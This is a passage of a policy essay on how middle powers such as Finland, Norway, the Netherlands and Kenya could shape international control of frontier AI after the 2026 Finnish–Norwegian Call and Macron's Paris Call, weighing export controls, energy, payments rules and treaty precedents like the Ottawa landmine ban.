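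### The UN, the G7 or the G20

Stubb would like the new institution to belong to the UN. Finland has a vote in the General Assembly but no seat of its own in the G7 or the G20, and a UN body would have the best claim to represent countries that build no frontier models. Støre has compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Call says only that states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution, and Stubb's own statement refers to international "bodies" in the plural. This vagueness probably helped the two men bring together governments that would disagree about a new agency's budget, powers and headquarters.

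António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and urged UN members to explore the institution, describing it in almost the same words as the Call (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). He cannot create it himself, because that would take a General Assembly resolution or a treaty.

Støre has also looked to the G7 and G20, although Norway belongs to neither. According to Eriksen, he accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China. Both are in the G20, and the United States is also in the G7. A smaller group can agree on details faster, but its host has a lot of influence. Trump, who holds the G20 presidency in 2026, said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, one of the Call's signatories, to the Miami summit.

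The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The United States will be more willing to discuss testing than global governance, so Burnham could begin with shared methods for evaluating agents. The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in the same year, which makes the G7 a less promising route to an agreement.

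Neither France nor Britain signed the Call at its launch. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that such governments might prefer to launch their own text and might not oppose the Call. France launched its own text seven weeks later.

### What changed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was open to companies as well as governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

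The list of signatories varies by source. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, and describes the list as "being updated". The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more recent, since all three additional governments had taken part in the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Even that list includes only five of the Call's 20 launch countries.

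Versions of the text also differ. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both list "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as areas where the signatories urgently want results. The Canadian version omits verification from the list.

The Paris text deals with agents better than the September Call does. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage that crosses borders. A month of lost bookings in Lisbon would hardly count as large-scale, but the owner could use the principle.

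Other promises are weaker. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing, but in Paris developers agreed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The proposed UN institution is no longer included. On incidents, the Paris signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

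The companies' signatures therefore came with undemanding commitments, because a text that OpenAI can sign on the day of a meeting will contain little that it finds hard to accept. The most useful commitment may be a modest one, to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format in a public repository. Kenya could then use those results without repeating the tests.

The two appeals together also have the support of eight of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes, which gives them more testing capacity than either list suggests. Australia, Canada, the EU (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore backed the September Call at its launch, and the Dutch list for Paris adds France, Japan and the United Kingdom. South Korea and the United States are on neither list.

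### What middle powers can use

The Call's 20 launch countries produce roughly 15% of the world's economic output, somewhat less than China. Adding the rest of the EU, Britain and Japan would raise the share to over 30%, more than the United States produces. Together, these countries would have considerable power as customers if they coordinated.

| Source of influence | Some countries that have it | How they could use it | Main weakness |
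|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | EU members, Japan, Canada | Admit only tested agents | Agents can cause harm where nobody sells them |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Delay new computing power | Slow, and harmful to allies |
| Data-centre sites and energy | Norway, Canada, UAE | Require inspection as a condition of building | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Research talent | Canada, United Kingdom, Singapore | Fund independent safety work | Companies pay more |
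| Testing institutes | United Kingdom, Singapore, Kenya | Run shared tests and publish results | Developers control access |
| Votes | Every UN member | Create and fund a UN body | Cannot bind companies |

The Netherlands has the most powerful single asset, ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Dutch government could refuse export licences unless the buyer's country accepted inspections of large AI projects. But most of these machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories also make chips for phones and cars. Existing machines would keep working, so a refusal would only limit the growth of computing power. Withholding maintenance would work faster but do even more damage to countries the Dutch want on their side.

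The economic damage to the Netherlands would be high too. ASML sold about €28 billion worth of equipment and services in 2024. It makes a vital part of its machines' light source in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off the supply. Under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Dutch control of this technology has so far served American policy, and using it against that policy would be very hard.

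Cheap hydroelectric power gives Norway some leverage over AI companies. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a data centre near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips and a capacity of 230 megawatts, or about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. If electricity there were three euro cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at the next best site, the company would save about €60 million a year. Norway could require logs, inspections and an emergency switch, but if these cost the company more than it saved, it would do better to build elsewhere. The saving could pay for a decent inspection system, but the chips alone would cost around $3 billion at $30,000 each, so it is not large enough to let Norway dictate how a company trains its models.

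Norway also has a sovereign wealth fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. It could vote for independent safety committees at these companies, or threaten to sell its shares. Selling would be expensive for Norwegians, whose government spends part of the fund's returns each year. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethics rules under which the fund sells shares, partly because the government feared that they would force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest technology companies. Voting would cost less, but with 1.5% of the votes the fund would have little influence unless other shareholders joined it.

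Kenya has much less to withhold. If it closed a data centre, it would hurt itself more than the developer. But its central bank supervises both its banks and M-Pesa, the mobile money service that most Kenyan adults use. The central bank could require them to reject any payment an agent makes without the customer's approval. That would put Portugal's rule into effect for the woman in Nairobi without a treaty or the developer's consent. Some companies might then launch their agents in Kenya late or not at all.

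Kenya can also offer things the coalition lacks. Its institute has helped test agents in Kiswahili, and Nairobi has the UN's only headquarters in Africa, which could host part of a new institution. If Kenya voted for shared safeguards, other governments would find it harder to dismiss them as a European project.

These examples suggest that carrying out most of their threats would hurt middle powers themselves, often before it affected a developer. Conditions on things they already regulate, such as payments and public contracts, would hurt them less and are easier to enforce. Eleven of the Call's 20 launch countries belong to NATO and depend on the United States for their defence, which makes a direct confrontation over AI unlikely.

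Many of these governments also want to join the AI race. On 3 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight European companies would work together on AI. ASML and Mistral are to develop computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). "We want to win this race," Macron said. Ursula von der Leyen, who signed the September Call, argued that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies and that Europe should invest where it was most dependent.

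More computing power in Europe would let European testers work on computers that an American company could not switch off. It would also give Europe something to bargain with. But a government spending billions to catch up will be tempted to be lenient with its own developers, and the United States and China will notice if it is.

### Access in exchange for safeguards

Governments that took part in the Global Dialogue's consultation ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means training people and providing the computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. A health minister whose hospitals have few doctors may well worry more about having no AI than about losing control of it.

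The UN's advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI initiatives. These countries have further reason to be wary. If they accept standards they did not help write, their small companies may have to pay for foreign certificates while established firms gain customers. A limit on frontier models could also leave poorer countries permanently dependent on whoever was ahead when the limit began.

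The coalition could address some of these concerns by offering countries computing time, training and test results. In return, a country would report serious incidents, require its cloud providers to check large customers, and keep untested agents out of sensitive uses such as banking. The country would also benefit from these safeguards, since people in Nairobi can lose money to a badly designed agent as easily as people in Oslo.

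The September Call contains only part of this offer. Its signatories promise access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", which would help a country judge an AI agent, but they do not promise the computing power to run one.

The advisory body proposed a global fund to fill that gap, and in February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion. Half of that would buy 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, or about 420 for each of the 118 countries. That is enough to run open models in local languages and to test agents, but not to compete at the frontier, since 420 chips would take almost two years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The countries would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and staff long after the first donation.

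Because the fund would depend on voluntary contributions, a government that passed a strict law in return for computing time would have no remedy if donors stopped contributing. The coalition could make its offer more credible by committing money for several years or by letting recipients suspend some of their duties if support stopped.

China is making a competing offer. In September 2024 it presented a plan at the UN for AI capacity-building, and that December it and Zambia launched a group of governments to promote it. Chinese companies provide capable open models for free, and China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would give developing countries another forum. Accepting the Chinese offer may make a government dependent on Chinese equipment, but does not require it to adopt the safeguards that Finland and Norway want.

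The United States has an offer too. In July 2025, Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American packages of chips, models and software. Developing countries can take help from both powers and also sign the Finnish–Norwegian Call. Asking them to choose would probably reduce support for the coalition. It would do better to base its safeguards on what an agent does, so that a Kenyan bank checks that the customer has approved the agent's action, regardless of whether the agent uses an American or a Chinese model.

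### Treaties without the great powers

Middle powers have made important treaties without the strongest states. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Earlier talks, which required consensus, had failed to produce one. Norway hosted the final negotiations, where governments refused an American request for exceptions. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

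The treaty still changed a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The United States, which never joined, largely kept to the ban for two decades, although it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Much of this success depended on the nature of landmines. A country that clears its own minefields makes its people safer even if no other country does the same. Mozambique, for example, finished clearing its known minefields in 2015 even though China had not signed the treaty. But Kenya cannot protect itself from an American AI agent by promising not to build one. Mines are also cheap, simple weapons of limited value to a great power, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to determine which of them is stronger.

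The 2008 ban on cluster bombs, which Norway also led, is a better precedent for influencing private companies. The United States did not join, but investors in several countries began to avoid manufacturers, and Norway's wealth fund excluded the American company Textron in 2009. Textron stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The ban had contributed to that climate, but so had an American decision to stop transfers to Saudi Arabia. AI developers also need investors and foreign customers, but they stand to make far larger profits from AI agents than Textron made from cluster bombs.

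A ban on the most powerful cyber agents could fail in the same way as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, with the countries that have the agents staying out and their allies unwilling to offend them. Countries without nuclear weapons negotiated the treaty at the UN and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Norway stayed away from the talks, because both rely on American nuclear protection.

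A coalition can also lose members when they feel threatened. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026, eight months before Stubb launched the Call. Estonia and Latvia, two other signatories of the Call, had left a few weeks before Finland. All three border Russia and concluded that they could not safely give up a weapon Russia kept. If an AI treaty required its members to do without defensive agents while attackers used them, some would probably leave for the same reason.

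The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used a mechanism that may suit AI better, although the United States supported that treaty from the start. Members had to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join. A coalition on AI could likewise allow agents in banking, health care and public services only if a recognised institute had tested them, wherever their developers were based. Companies would have a reason to seek testing even if their home governments did not require it. The United States might respond with tariffs, as Trump has threatened over European technology rules.

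Such a coalition could begin without the UN's permission, and the institutes that backed the two appeals could agree on the first tests among themselves. Its members would have to keep their requirements open to products from every country and let developing countries help write them. Otherwise, a rule that Kenya's president had asked for could shut a Kenyan company out of Europe.
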